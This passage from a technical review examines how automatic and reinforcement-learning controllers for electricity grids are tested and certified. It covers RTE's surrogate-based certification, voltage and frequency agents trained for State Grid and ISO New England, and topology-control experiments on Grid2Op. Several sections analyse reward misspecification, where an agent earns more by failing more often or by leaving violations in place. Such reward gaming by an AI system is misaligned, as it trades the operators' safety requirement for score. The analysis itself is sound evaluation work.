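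The researchers tried the workflow on an invented network of 5 lines and 10 nodes, where the controller succeeded in about 90.4% of scenarios. With a limit of 100,000 simulations, the surrogate let them cover over 125,000 scenarios, and the confidence interval shrank from 0.49 to 0.41 percentage points. The gain was modest but still growing, as the workflow was simulating fewer than half of new scenarios by the end. The researchers replaced the real NAZA algorithm with a simple rule that scaled down all renewable output by a common factor, because NAZA relies on how flows have recently changed and the scenarios had no time dimension.

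### How the surrogate can miss the controller

In the 2025 study, Houdouin and Saludjian used a simpler surrogate that predicts only the loading of the most heavily loaded line, where 1 means 100% of its limit. If the prediction is $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of congestion is

$$p_{\text{congestion}}=1-\Phi\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They accept a prediction if this probability is below 1% or above 99%, which means that $\mu$ must be at least 2.33 standard deviations from 1. A predicted loading of 90% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points passes, and the workflow skips the simulation. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of congestion is about 2.3% and the simulator has to run.

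They also put the controller's curtailment into the simulator, and this exposed a serious problem. Consider one wind farm and one line. The loading rises in proportion to the wind until the controller starts to curtail, and then stays flat:

$$y=m\cdot\min\left(x,\ F_{\max}/m\right)$$

Here $x$ is the available wind power, $m$ converts power to line loading, and $F_{\max}$ is the loading at which the controller holds the line. A Gaussian process of this kind is suited to smooth curves and fits the sharp corner badly. If the first few simulations all fall on the rising part, the surrogate extends that rise in a straight line and predicts with high confidence that every windy day will bring an overload. The workflow accepts those predictions, so it never runs the simulations that would reveal the curtailment. The resulting certificate is wrong, and drawing more scenarios does not correct it.

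This mistake makes a good controller look bad, but a surrogate could also miss real failures. For example, a battery might keep a line within its limit until the battery is full, after which the loading climbs again. A surrogate trained only on the flat part of the loading curve might then predict safety in the scenarios where the controller fails.

One possible remedy is to simulate some scenarios at random even when the surrogate is confident. Houdouin and Saludjian reject this as wasteful, since most of those scenarios would be harmless. But they don't discuss one advantage of random checks, which is that the surrogate's error rate can be measured without relying on its own estimate of uncertainty. If 300 randomly chosen predictions all agree with the simulator, the error rate among accepted predictions is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 2,995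 simulations, as many as testing the controller directly.

Their own solution is to add an extra term to the standard deviation and reduce it as the work proceeds:

$$\sigma_{\text{ru}}(n)=\frac{\sigma^0_{\text{ru}}}{\alpha^n}$$

In the experiment, $\sigma^0_{\text{ru}}$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 1.2. At the start, these values force a simulation whenever the predicted loading is between about 77% and 123%. Scenarios near the corner are therefore simulated, while windless scenarios fall well outside that range and don't need to be. If the extra term never shrank, the workflow would have to keep simulating borderline scenarios forever.

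The weakness is that the term shrinks on a fixed schedule, whether or not the surrogate has captured all the corners. By the 18th iteration it is too small to force a simulation even at a predicted loading of 99%. If the controller behaves differently in some rare combination of wind and sun that hasn't come up by then, the original problem can return. Houdouin and Saludjian acknowledge that other options are possible, including more complex schedules and conformal prediction, which calibrates error margins on data without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

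### The Jalancourt test

The method was tested on a model of Jalancourt, a real zone in Burgundy with 15 lines and 13 renewable units. Other zones have up to a hundred lines and nodes. The simulated controller curtailed as little power as possible while keeping every line at or below 99% of its limit. It always succeeded, so the true failure probability was zero.

The researchers compared three ways of estimating the probability of failure from 2,000 scenarios. Two train a surrogate on 130 simulations and then rely on it completely. Latin hypercube sampling spreads the 130 scenarios evenly over the range of possible inputs, and the Bayesian method chooses them based on the results of earlier simulations. The third method, which adds extra uncertainty that shrinks, keeps running simulations while it estimates the probability, and used about 206.

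| Method | Estimated failure probability (true value: 0) | Scenarios simulated | Scenarios misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin hypercube sampling | 8.1% ± 1.2 | 6.5% | 12.80% |
| Bayesian | 0.9% ± 0.4 | 6.5% | 4.65% |
| Shrinking extra uncertainty | 0.3% ± 0.1 | 10.3% | 0.34% |

The new method was the most accurate, but it also ran nearly 60% more simulations than the other two. Houdouin and Saludjian call the comparison illustrative, since any of the methods can be accurate with enough simulations. They claim that the new method helps because users don't have to decide in advance how many are enough. However, this makes it hard to plan computing time, since users don't know how many simulations the workflow will need.

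Even the best estimate is too high for a strict certificate. The fictional voltage team's limit was 0.1%, so a controller that never makes a mistake would have failed with an estimate of 0.3%. Simulating all 2,000 scenarios directly would have shown no failures and given an upper bound of 0.15%.

A larger problem is that the controller never failed. Every misclassified scenario was therefore a false alarm, and the test doesn't show whether the surrogate would miss a real overload. A surrogate that always predicted "no congestion" would have scored perfectly without any simulations. A better test would include a controller with known faults, some of them in rare scenarios, and count how many of those faults the workflow finds.

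### What the simulator leaves out

The Jalancourt controller could not fail in the test because it chooses its curtailments with the same linear formula that the simulator uses to calculate flows, so it predicts the simulated grid's response exactly. A real controller could fail because a measurement is wrong, a message arrives late, a wind farm responds slowly, or a switching operation elsewhere has changed the matrix $M$. The test includes none of these, and it also leaves out batteries, switching and voltage limits.

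Each scenario is a single moment, so the test cannot show what happens over several 15-second cycles while a 45-second curtailment takes effect. Scenarios that covered a period of time would be much harder for the surrogate to model. One hour has 240 control cycles, and describing the output of 13 renewable units in every cycle takes 3,120 numbers instead of 13. Houdouin and colleagues had already excluded switching near the zone from their scenarios, partly because it would add too many dimensions.

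The surrogate has not yet saved RTE substantial computing time, because both studies used simulators that were already fast. RTE had 18 controllers in service by the end of 2024, so they must have been approved on other evidence.

RTE's research programme for 2025–2028 would address some of these gaps with a platform that simulates the electrical grid together with the software and communication networks the controllers depend on. RTE intends to use it to qualify controllers before they enter service, to maintain them, and to study how they respond to incidents. No published test yet appears to combine the surrogate with a realistic simulator.

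### What a new version would invalidate

Neither study covers re-certification, so the following analysis is an inference from how the workflow operates. Suppose RTE has certified a controller for one zone and then something changes. How much of the old evidence survives depends on what changed:

| Change | Stored simulation results | Surrogate | Failure estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New controller software or settings | Valid only where the new version would issue the same commands | Needs retraining | Invalid |
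| Some weather patterns become more common | Still valid | Usable near scenarios already simulated | Needs new scenarios |
| New line in the zone, or a corrected grid model | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

When the software changes, engineers can find the reusable results without running the grid simulator. They feed the recorded measurements from each old simulation into the new version and compare its commands with the old ones. If the commands match at every step, the simulation would have gone the same way with the new version, given the same random events. This happens on a windless day, for example, when neither version does anything. If the commands differ, the old record is no longer valid after the first difference, and the engineers have to simulate the rest.

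Keeping the old surrogate would be dangerous because it could hide errors in the new version. Suppose a software error makes the new version curtail too little, so that a line reaches 104%. The old surrogate has learned that curtailment holds this line at 99%, and it may predict this with a very small standard deviation. The workflow would then skip the simulation that would have revealed the error. Engineers should therefore retrain the surrogate on results that are valid for the new version and reset the extra uncertainty to its starting value.

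Comparing the failure rates of two versions can also be misleading, because the rate counts only manageable scenarios. For example, 9,000 of 10,000 scenarios might be manageable for the old version, which fails in 9 of them, a rate of 0.1%. The new version controls an additional battery, so 9,800 are manageable, and it fails in 49 of them, a rate of 0.5%. If every unmanageable scenario ends in an overload, total overloads fall from 1,009 to 249, even though the failure rate is five times as high. The certificate should report both the failure rate and the total number of overloads, and define "manageable" in a way that doesn't depend on the version under test.

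Such changes are already on the way. CRE gave Enedis, the main distribution operator, until January 2026 to make Reflex, its scheme for adjusting renewable output, compatible with NAZA. RTE is also developing algorithms for voltage problems and for higher-voltage lines, along with a system to coordinate its automatic controllers so that their actions don't conflict. As the zones fill up, a change to one controller could alter the flows that neighbouring controllers manage, and RTE might then have to re-certify controllers whose software is unchanged.

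## Voltage and frequency agents in China and New England: revising the reward

RTE's engineers can change a NAZA controller by editing its model or its optimisation, but to change a learned controller, engineers revise the reward, retrain, and then find out what else has changed. Di Shi and co-authors did this repeatedly between 2019 and 2024 with learned controllers they call agents, first for State Grid Corporation of China and later with ISO New England, which operates the transmission grid in six US states. None of their studies covers a full certification cycle, but several change the reward and report test results.

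### Grid Mind and its reproduction

Grid Mind controls voltage by changing generator set points. (An unrelated AI assistant for grid operators at Argonne National Laboratory has the same name.) In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Diao, Wang and colleagues trained it on a simulated grid with 14 buses, or connection points, and five generators. The agent picks a set point for every generator, and the simulator calculates the resulting voltages. If any voltage is outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., the agent tries again.

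Thayer and Overbye (2020) reproduced the experiment and listed its rewards in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*. A step earns 100 if it brings every voltage within the limits, −50 if any voltage is still outside them, and −100 if a voltage is extremely high or low. The episode's score is the average over its steps, so fixing the voltages in one step scores 100, in two steps (−50 + 100)/2 = 25, and in three steps 0.

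In their last experiment, Diao and colleagues raised the reward for a one-step fix to 200 and gave no reward while a violation remained. The agent did well on 10,000 new cases, but they didn't run the earlier agent on the same cases, so it's impossible to tell whether the new reward helped. They also left a little random exploration on during the test, so they were not testing a frozen policy.

Thayer and Overbye found that the original test was easy. Without line outages, their agent succeeded in all 5,000 test episodes using only two of its 3,125 possible actions. Two fixed settings were enough because every episode began with voltages that were too high, and no load level in the test made any voltage too low. With outages, the success rate fell to 83.8%. If its first action failed, the agent sometimes repeated it, or cycled through the same few actions, until the episode ended. The reproduction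 may not be exact, since the slide presentation *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) gives the agent only 120 actions.

They then built a harder test, with loads from 60% to 140% of normal and one line always out of service, and compared two rewards. One depended on how far each voltage moved towards the permitted range, and the other mainly on the net number of buses whose voltage moved in the right direction. With the same observations and algorithm, the agent trained on the first reward fixed 36.2% of the episodes that began with a violation, while the agent trained on the second fixed only 9.6%. Random actions fixed 16.5%. The second reward may have done worse because counting buses gives more credit for tiny improvements at many buses than for a large improvement at the worst one. A simple rule that adjusts the generator nearest to the worst voltage fixed 40.8%, more than either agent.

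### Six weeks in a Jiangsu control centre

In November 2019, State Grid's Jiangsu company installed a prototype in its control centre. The prototype exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the software that operators use to monitor and control the grid. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, tested the prototype on the Zhangjiagang city grid, which has 45 substations and 12 generators. The agent had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 p.u. and lines within their ratings while reducing transmission losses.

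The team trained several agents offline on stored snapshots of the grid, then continued training the best one online as new snapshots arrived. Three training processes ran in parallel, with updates twice a week, and the team used whichever agent performed best. Over six weeks the prototype gave "valid controls" for 99.41% of 7,249 snapshots. A voltage was outside its limits in 1,019 of the snapshots, and the agent fixed the problem completely in 1,014 and improved the other five.

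At two updates a week for six weeks, these figures combine results from about a dozen versions, each of which would have handled about 600 snapshots. Even 600 independent snapshots without a failure would only show a failure rate below 0.5%, and snapshots taken five minutes apart are far from independent. The only check Diao and colleagues report for an update is choosing the best performer. They don't mention a pass mark, a set of past failures to rerun, or a way of returning to the previous version.

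Their separate training and test sets also overlapped. They added two copies of the data to the original, shuffled the result, and set aside 20% for testing. If they shuffled all three copies together, about 96% ($1-0.2^2$) of the test snapshots also had at least one copy in the training set.

The printed reward has a problem that engineers could find without a simulator. Suppose one bus is at 1.08 p.u., just above its limit. An action that leaves it there receives

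$$-\frac{(1.08-1.07)(1.08-0.97)}{100}\approx-0.00001$$

An action that fixes the voltage but raises losses by 1% receives a reward of −1 − 50 × 0.01 = −1.5. The reward for that step therefore favours leaving the violation in place. The conflict disappears if the fix also reduces losses, because the reward is then above 50. The formula may contain a misprint, since *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which also used Jiangsu data, gave voltage violations 100,000 times as much weight.

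Zhou and colleagues tested different success bonuses on 10,433 real snapshots, all starting with a violation. With no bonus, training never produced a good policy. Training took 3,400 steps with a bonus of 1 and 900 steps with a bonus of 80 or more. Replacing the graded penalty for remaining violations with a flat −1 made little difference as long as the bonus was large enough.

The resulting agent needed one step for each case it solved, while random actions took about 12. However, it left 22 of the 1,000 test cases unsolved, compared with 13 for random actions, which had up to 1,000 attempts per case. When the agent added some randomness to its actions, it left 16 unsolved and took about three steps. Average speed doesn't account for the unsolved cases, so engineers have to count them separately.

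### From advice to commands

"Deployed" in Jiangsu probably meant that the agent gave advice. In the original Grid Mind design, operators verify each proposed action before it is carried out, and Shi and Wang described an assistant to operators as their medium-term goal. In 2020, Diao and colleagues described a separate pilot of closed-loop control, in which commands go straight to equipment. The pilot, which was still under way, was to switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. Its outcome is unclear.

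*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar prototype in an unnamed provincial control centre in East China. An AC power flow calculation checks each action before implementation. The researchers left the existing automatic voltage control in service and tested the agent's actions on top of it. The results come from recorded snapshots, some from 2020, and do not show that the agent routinely controlled equipment.

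They recommend retraining the agent every day, which helps it keep up with changes in the grid but makes statistical certification much harder. Under the worked example's rules, a year of daily versions would share one 5% error allowance. To meet a 0.1% limit on the failure rate, each version would have to pass about 8,900 fresh scenarios without a single failure. The grid produces only 288 five-minute snapshots a day, so nearly all the scenarios would have to be synthetic.

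At least one learned controller in China now issues live commands. State Grid's Zhejiang company is running a pilot on the distribution grid of Xinchang County, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). On 12 June 2026, as solar output surged, the agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five lines were operated, which eliminated a reverse flow of power. Xinhua does not say how the company tests new versions of the agent.

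### New England: wrong models and unseen outages

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents against several of grid operators' concerns. Five of the seven authors worked at ISO New England, but all the tests were simulations. They used the 14-bus grid, a synthetic 200-bus model of Illinois, and ISO New England's own model, reduced from about 21,000 buses to 1,200.

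Because the grid model used in training is never exactly right, the researchers introduced errors into its line impedances, which determine how power divides between routes, and then tested the agents on the correct model. The error was 8% or 20% on one line, or up to 20% in either direction on every line. They used 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes, with five random seeds. The agents still corrected the voltages, usually in one step, though the errors could make them less effective at reducing losses. This experiment covered only the two smaller grids.

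The researchers also trained and tested agents on outages. On the 200-bus grid, they disconnected the ten most heavily loaded lines at random, with 20,000 scenarios for training and 10,000 for testing. On the New England model, they trained an agent with 20 selected outages, each removing one or two elements, and tested it on ten new outages in 5,000 scenarios. The agent fixed every violation in one step.

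If the 5,000 scenarios were independent, they would put the failure rate below 0.06%, but only for the ten outages tested. For outages in general, the sample size is ten, which would give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate even if the researchers had picked the outages at random. An N-1 claim would require testing each of the reduced model's branches, of which there are about 3,400.

### A reward for leaving equipment alone

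Operators also prefer to move as little equipment as possible. The 200-bus grid has 17 tap-changing transformers, which adjust voltage in mechanical steps. The original reward didn't discourage moving them, so Shi and colleagues added a term:

$$r=\begin{cases}R_p+\varepsilon N & \text{all voltages within 0.95 to 1.05}\\-R_n+\varepsilon N & \text{some outside, but all within 0.8 to 1.2}\\R_{\text{penalty}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

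Here $N$ is the number of transformers left unchanged and $\varepsilon$ is the weight on leaving them alone. They trained three agents at each of three weights and tested each agent on 10,000 scenarios. With $\varepsilon=0$, the first agent moved all 17 transformers in 2,605 scenarios. With $\varepsilon=2$ or 3, no agent ever moved all 17. The averages below are calculated from their counts:

| Agent | Transformers moved, $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=2$ | $\varepsilon=3$ |
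|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 10.6 | 5.5 or fewer |
| 2 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 10.2 |

(For agent 1 at $\varepsilon=3$, the published counts cover only 6,133 scenarios and stop at five transformers. The figure assumes that the agent moved fewer than five in the rest.)

The new term worked, but much better for some agents than for others. At $\varepsilon=2$, agent 3 still moved more than 14 transformers on average, while agent 1 moved fewer than 11. The same reward can produce quite different policies, so a certificate for one agent does not carry over to another.

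The missing figure is the number of voltage violations left at each weight. Shi and colleagues say that control remained reliable, but the bonus makes it possible for an agent to earn more by failing more often. Suppose $R_p=100$ and $R_n=50$, as in Grid Mind. In a single scenario, moving $k$ transformers to fix a violation is better than doing nothing if

$$R_p+\varepsilon(17-k)>-R_n+17\varepsilon\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon k<R_p+R_n$$

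At $\varepsilon=3$, the left side is at most 51 and the right side is 150, so fixing the voltage is always the better choice. This looks like enough protection.

But a policy is one rule for all scenarios, and training improves its average. Policy A moves eight transformers and fixes the voltage in 99% of scenarios. Policy B moves five and fixes it in 97%. Assuming one step per scenario and no collapses, their average rewards at $\varepsilon=3$ are

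$$A:\ 0.99(100)-0.01(50)+3(9)=125.5$$
$$B:\ 0.97(100)-0.03(50)+3(12)=131.5$$

Policy B scores higher despite failing three times as often, because leaving one more transformer untouched raises the score as much as cutting the failure rate by two percentage points. If training can find a policy that both avoids failures and leaves transformers untouched, the two goals don't conflict, but confirming this would require counting the violations.

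### East China: frequency restored, lines overloaded

The conflict between two requirements is easier to see in frequency control. When a large source of power fails, other generators have to make up the difference quickly or the grid's frequency falls. In East China, five provincial grids share the shortfall in fixed proportions based on their spare capacity. This restores the frequency but often overloads the lines between provinces.

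In *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained agents to choose the generators' outputs while accounting for both problems. They created 100,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases by taking operating data from May to August 2021, varying the loads by up to 10%, and simulating failures of two high-voltage direct-current links. The grid model had 579 generators and 49 monitored lines or groups of lines.

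They included overloads in the reward and also limited them with a constraint. In simplified form, training solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tc_t\Big]\le\bar C$$

where $c_t$ is the number of overloaded lines and $\bar C$ is the limit on its expected total. A multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on overloads. It rises while the expected total is above the limit and falls when it is below.

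Sharing the shortfall in proportion to spare capacity left at least one overload in each of the 20,000 test cases. The five agents, which differed only in their random seeds, corrected the frequency every time but left overloads in 0, 0, 68, 86 and 16 cases. All five would have received a perfect score in an evaluation of frequency alone.

The researchers had no agent trained without the constraint, so the drop from 20,000 cases to at most 86 doesn't measure the constraint's effect. Their reward already penalised overloads, which may have been enough. Adding constraints does not always help, as the RL2Grid results showed.

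The constraint applies to an expected total, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method guarantees that the grid stays within its limits. The agent with 86 failures left 99 overloads in 20,000 cases, or about 0.005 per case, so it would satisfy an average limit of 0.01. A stricter limit would reduce overloads but still allow some unless it were zero and training met it exactly.

The printed reward also penalises a power imbalance only while a line is overloaded. Once the overloads are gone, the reward depends only on cost or losses, so a policy could save money by generating too little. The tests found no frequency failures, so this did not happen in practice. But a later change to the cost term could make it happen, so engineers would have to test frequency again even after a change meant only to reduce costs.

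### Testing a revised reward

For the New England transformers, engineers could treat the voltage limits as a requirement and use the number of movements only to choose between agents that meet it. They would run all nine agents and the controller already in service on the same development scenarios, and count voltage violations, line overloads and failed power flows separately. They should also compare which scenarios each agent fails, because two agents with 40 failures each may have none in common, and every failure that the existing controller avoids is a regression.

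The new term needs its own tests because an agent may earn the bonus in an unwelcome way. $N$ counts the transformers that stay still but does not measure how far the others move, so an agent could leave 12 alone and move the other five to the ends of their ranges, leaving no room to respond to the next disturbance. Engineers should therefore record the size of each movement and follow the grid over several consecutive decisions, including what happens when the first action fails. They should also compare the agent with fixed settings and a simple rule to see whether the scenarios are difficult enough to require a learned controller.

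If an agent fails mainly because its training included too few examples of an outage, engineers should change the training scenarios before adjusting the reward again. If they choose one agent before certification, it needs 2,995 clean scenarios, as in the worked example. If they instead test all nine agents and deploy the one that passes with the fewest movements, each agent needs about 5,200.

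## Topology and dispatch experiments: finding failures and changing the training scenarios

Engineers have to know why a controller failed to choose between a new reward and new training scenarios. Much of the public evidence comes from topology control, which relieves overloads by switching lines or busbar connections. All the experiments below ran in simulation, and most cover no more than one round of repair.

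### The Grid2Op simulator

Most of these experiments use Grid2Op, RTE's open-source grid simulator. RL2Grid is built on it, and both use five-minute steps. An episode ends early if demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes disconnected. Some versions add an "opponent" that disconnects lines without warning, and the controller can't reconnect them for several steps.

In 2019, RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network to encourage research on such controllers. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that conventional optimisation works poorly for switching because there are too many possible configurations and because many methods treat the grid as a single snapshot, even though each decision affects the next.

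A simulated blackout differs somewhat from a real one. Marchesini and colleagues point out that Grid2Op disconnects a line after a sustained overload, whereas real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. They add that real operators can't connect every element to every busbar. A controller might therefore avoid a blackout in the simulator by using an action that doesn't exist on the real grid.

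### From a failed episode to its cause

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, describe one failure step by step. An attacker cuts the line between stations 9 and 10. One step later, the line between stations 4 and 5 is overloaded. After six steps the grid is unstable, and a blackout soon follows. The cut started the trouble, but it doesn't explain why the controller failed to respond. Engineers could test four explanations by replaying the episode with the same random events:

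| Possible cause | What the replay would show | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing action | No available action keeps the grid up | The controller's set of actions, or the operating domain |
| Misleading observation | The controller acts correctly when it receives the true values | Measurement checks, or training with faulty data |
| Badly weighted reward | A sequence that saves the grid earns less than the one that failed | The reward |
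| Unseen outage | The saving sequence earns more, but training rarely or never included this outage | The training scenarios |

It makes sense to check for a missing action first, since retraining can't fix that. In this example, Pan and colleagues retrained the agent with an attacker, and it then survived the same cut. The necessary actions must therefore have been available all along. The observation type and the reward hadn't changed either, so the training scenarios are the most likely cause.

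Engineers with thousands of failures to study first need a way to group them. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) tested three agents on 1,662 one-week scenarios on a 118-bus grid, running each scenario ten times with different random events. The first agent never acted. The second switched substations when a line reached 95% of its capacity, and the third also looked for better overall topologies when a line reached 85%. The researchers counted failures in 99%, 70% and 69% of runs, respectively.

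Lehna and colleagues described each of the 39,635 failures by the state of the grid one step before the collapse, then used a clustering algorithm to sort them into five groups. In the largest group, with 39% of failures, many substations had changed their configuration since the start. Another 30% had many disconnected lines, and 23% had unusually low demand. The rest had unusually high power flows or generation.

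These groups do not establish what caused the failures. The changed-topology group contains about 60% of the two active agents' failures, but it also contains 10% of the failures of the agent that never acted, so excessive switching cannot explain every failure in the group. Episodes in this group also lasted longest, with a median of 496 steps, so the changes may have accumulated while the agents were keeping the grid running.

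Tracing particular failures was more informative. In 4,057 failures, about 10% of the total, the opponent had cut the line between substations 21 and 22. The controller cannot reduce the demand there, the only generator that can supply it is at substation 18, and the lines in between overload and trip in less than three steps. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error and suggest allowing load shedding (deliberately cutting off some customers). Adding more of these outages to the training scenarios would only give the controller more episodes it can't win. Removing them from the test would reduce failures by about a tenth without improving the controller, so a certificate would have to list the outage as an exclusion.

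They also trained a model to warn of failures up to 25 minutes ahead. It correctly predicted failure or survival in 87% of cases, both on its own test scenarios and on separate data from RTE. However, about half the cases in their dataset were failures. If a collapse were imminent in only one of every 1,000 states, a model that was right 87% of the time about both outcomes would give about 150 false alarms for every correct one.

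### Retraining against a learned attacker

Pan and colleagues created harder training scenarios by training an attacker. It observes the grid and disconnects lines, at most once every 50 steps, and its reward is the negative of the grid agent's. If $J(\theta,\theta')$ is the agent's expected total reward, with $\theta$ the agent's parameters and $\theta'$ the attacker's, the two stages are

$$\theta'^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta'}J(\theta_0,\theta')\qquad\text{then}\qquad \max_{\theta}J(\theta,\theta'^{*})$$

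In the first stage the agent is fixed at $\theta_0$, and in the second the attacker is fixed.

They applied this to an agent from KAIST, a Korean university, that had won a 2020 competition. They trained it for 100 epochs without attacks and another 100 with them, on a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. For comparison, they also retrained it with an attacker that cut lines at random. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout in ten test scenarios, with a maximum of 864 steps, or three days:

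| Attacker in the test | Original agent | Retrained on random cuts | Retrained on the learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 746 | 864 |
| Random | 65 | 102 | 308 |
| Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 44 | 141 | 419 |
| Learned | 46 | 24 | 333 |

The bottom-right result isn't an independent test of the repair, because the same attacker was used in training and testing, and the agent may have learned its attack patterns. The two random attackers weren't used to retrain this agent, so the increases from 65 to 308 steps and from 44 to 419 are better evidence of a general improvement. Training on random cuts helped much less, and may even have made the agent more vulnerable to the learned attacker.

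Pan and colleagues did not test the repaired agent against a new attacker trained to exploit it, and they leave repeated training of both sides to future work. The old attacker learned to exploit weaknesses that retraining may have removed, so it could miss any that retraining introduced. Even against the old attacker, the repaired agent lasted little more than a day on average.

They also restricted the attackers to about a sixth of the lines and excluded those whose loss caused an immediate blackout. Excluding those lines is reasonable for training, since the agent has no chance to respond to their loss, but they are the most important lines for an N-1 test.

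Another experiment by Pan and colleagues shows why a good score without attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Without attacks, the KAIST agent lasted 790 steps and the third-placed agent from the same competition lasted 451. They then trained an attacker against the third-placed agent. That agent lasted 186 steps under its attacks, while the KAIST agent lasted only 118.

### A curriculum with looser line limits

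An outage can also be too hard for an agent to learn from. In *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading*, Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem on a 14-bus grid in PyPOWNET, another RTE simulator. Their first agent earned +1 for every step without a collapse and −1 for a collapse. After 5,000 training episodes, it still couldn't prevent a collapse for more than 50 steps.

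They identified three problems. Half of the 312 switching actions were duplicates, because swapping a substation's two busbars makes no electrical difference. Many of the 438 inputs were correlated or on very different scales. The reward also gave no warning of an overload, since it stayed at +1 until the grid collapsed. They removed the duplicate actions, reduced the inputs to 164, and introduced a reward that adds up the following term over all lines:

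$$R(x)=\begin{cases}0.95-x & x\le 0.95\\ \alpha(0.95-x) & x>0.95\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the line's current as a fraction of its limit, and a collapse carries a penalty of 100. If the weight $\alpha$ is 1, a line at 120% loses 0.25, which a single line at 70% offsets. If $\alpha=10$, offsetting the overloaded line takes ten such lines.

The agent now lasted over 200 steps in a few scenarios, but most still failed after 100. A risky topology typically led to a collapse within five steps, so the agent saw few examples of how to avoid or escape one. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues therefore made the simulator more forgiving at first and tightened it in stages:

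| Level | When an overloaded line disconnects | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 1 |
| 2 | After 15 consecutive steps above twice its limit | 5 |
| 3 | After 3 consecutive steps above its limit, or immediately above 1.5 times its limit | 10 |

The limits in the reward stayed the same, so the agent lost reward for overloads even at level 1. It moved up a level once it could run the grid for more than 1,000 steps in at least 25 of the 50 training scenarios. This happened after 6,000 and again after 14,000 of the 30,000 episodes.

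The agent completed 120 of 150 test scenarios, all at level 3 and 2,000 steps long. A comparison agent had the same type of reward, actions and inputs, and also trained for 30,000 episodes, but at level 3 throughout. It completed only a few scenarios and usually failed within 500 steps. This is good evidence that the curriculum caused the difference, although the comparison seems to rest on only one trained agent of each kind.

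RTE tested the agent more independently in its 2019 competition, using hidden scenarios that the developers couldn't have tuned it to. The agent succeeded on all of them, but the developers don't say how many there were. Since the agent failed 30 of 150 other scenarios, the hidden set was probably either easier or small.

A more direct way to use failures is to restart training from them. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini recorded the states in which an agent acted unsafely while controlling generation on a six-substation grid. They started some later episodes in those states and the rest in random ones, reducing the share of restarts from unsafe states to zero during training. Across 50 runs per method, this increased the average reward and reduced how often lines exceeded 95% of capacity. These results show that restarts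 help an agent learn. However, they are averages from training, and the paper describes no separate test of how often the finished policy would fail.

### Recent scores on small and large grids

Topology agents have improved since these experiments, but mainly on small grids. RL2Grid's best survival rate was 99% on its smallest grid and at most 29% on the larger ones. Without the hand-written idle rule, the algorithm that reached 99% survived only 74% of the time. Agents that adjusted generation instead of topology did worse, reaching 25% at best.

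The newest result, from August 2026, is also for a 14-bus grid. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, the chess and Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. When a line approaches its limit, their agent simulates up to 250 continuations before it acts. It survived 98.4% of a four-week episode on average, compared with 91.8% for a strong agent without search.

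They tested six rewards, and the best was the simplest, which gives 1 while the grid is up and 0 after a collapse or an illegal action. A reward with four weighted terms reached only 56%. The simple reward's success seems to contradict Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues, who had abandoned a similar two-valued reward as uninformative. It probably worked here because the search compares how long the grid survives after each action, which gives a useful signal even when every step before a collapse earns the same reward. The earlier agent had to learn which actions kept the grid up longer by trial and error. A reward that caused failures under one training method may work well under another, so engineers who change the method should repeat the diagnosis.

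The 98.4% figure is the average of the peak scores from four training runs. Zetto and colleagues report testing on a held-out 10% of their 1,004 scenarios, but the results table refers to 101 "training" scenarios. Since 101 is about 10% of 1,004, the label may be a mistake. Even if these scenarios were held out from training, they were used to select each run's peak, so certification would require a third set. An average of 98.4% could also mean that about 3% of episodes collapsed halfway through.

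Search also changes what has to be certified. A version without a learned policy or value function to guide the search survived almost as long as the original, 7,220 steps against 7,250. If most of the skill comes from simulating ahead, an error in the grid model could do more harm than a badly trained neural network. Controllers that score well still need to be explainable. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that human operators must be able to audit what such controllers recommend.

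### Wrong measurements

In the attacks above, the agent saw the true state of a damaged grid. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, left the grid alone and altered the data that the agent received. They tested an existing topology agent on a 14-bus grid, in 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps, with three sources of error:

- Random errors imitate sensor faults. A faulty value becomes zero or changes by a random factor, and stays wrong for 30 minutes on average.
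- A gradient attack changes every input slightly, by at most 10%, to make the agent's preferred action look worse.
- A learned attacker uses reinforcement learning to choose when to interfere and how.

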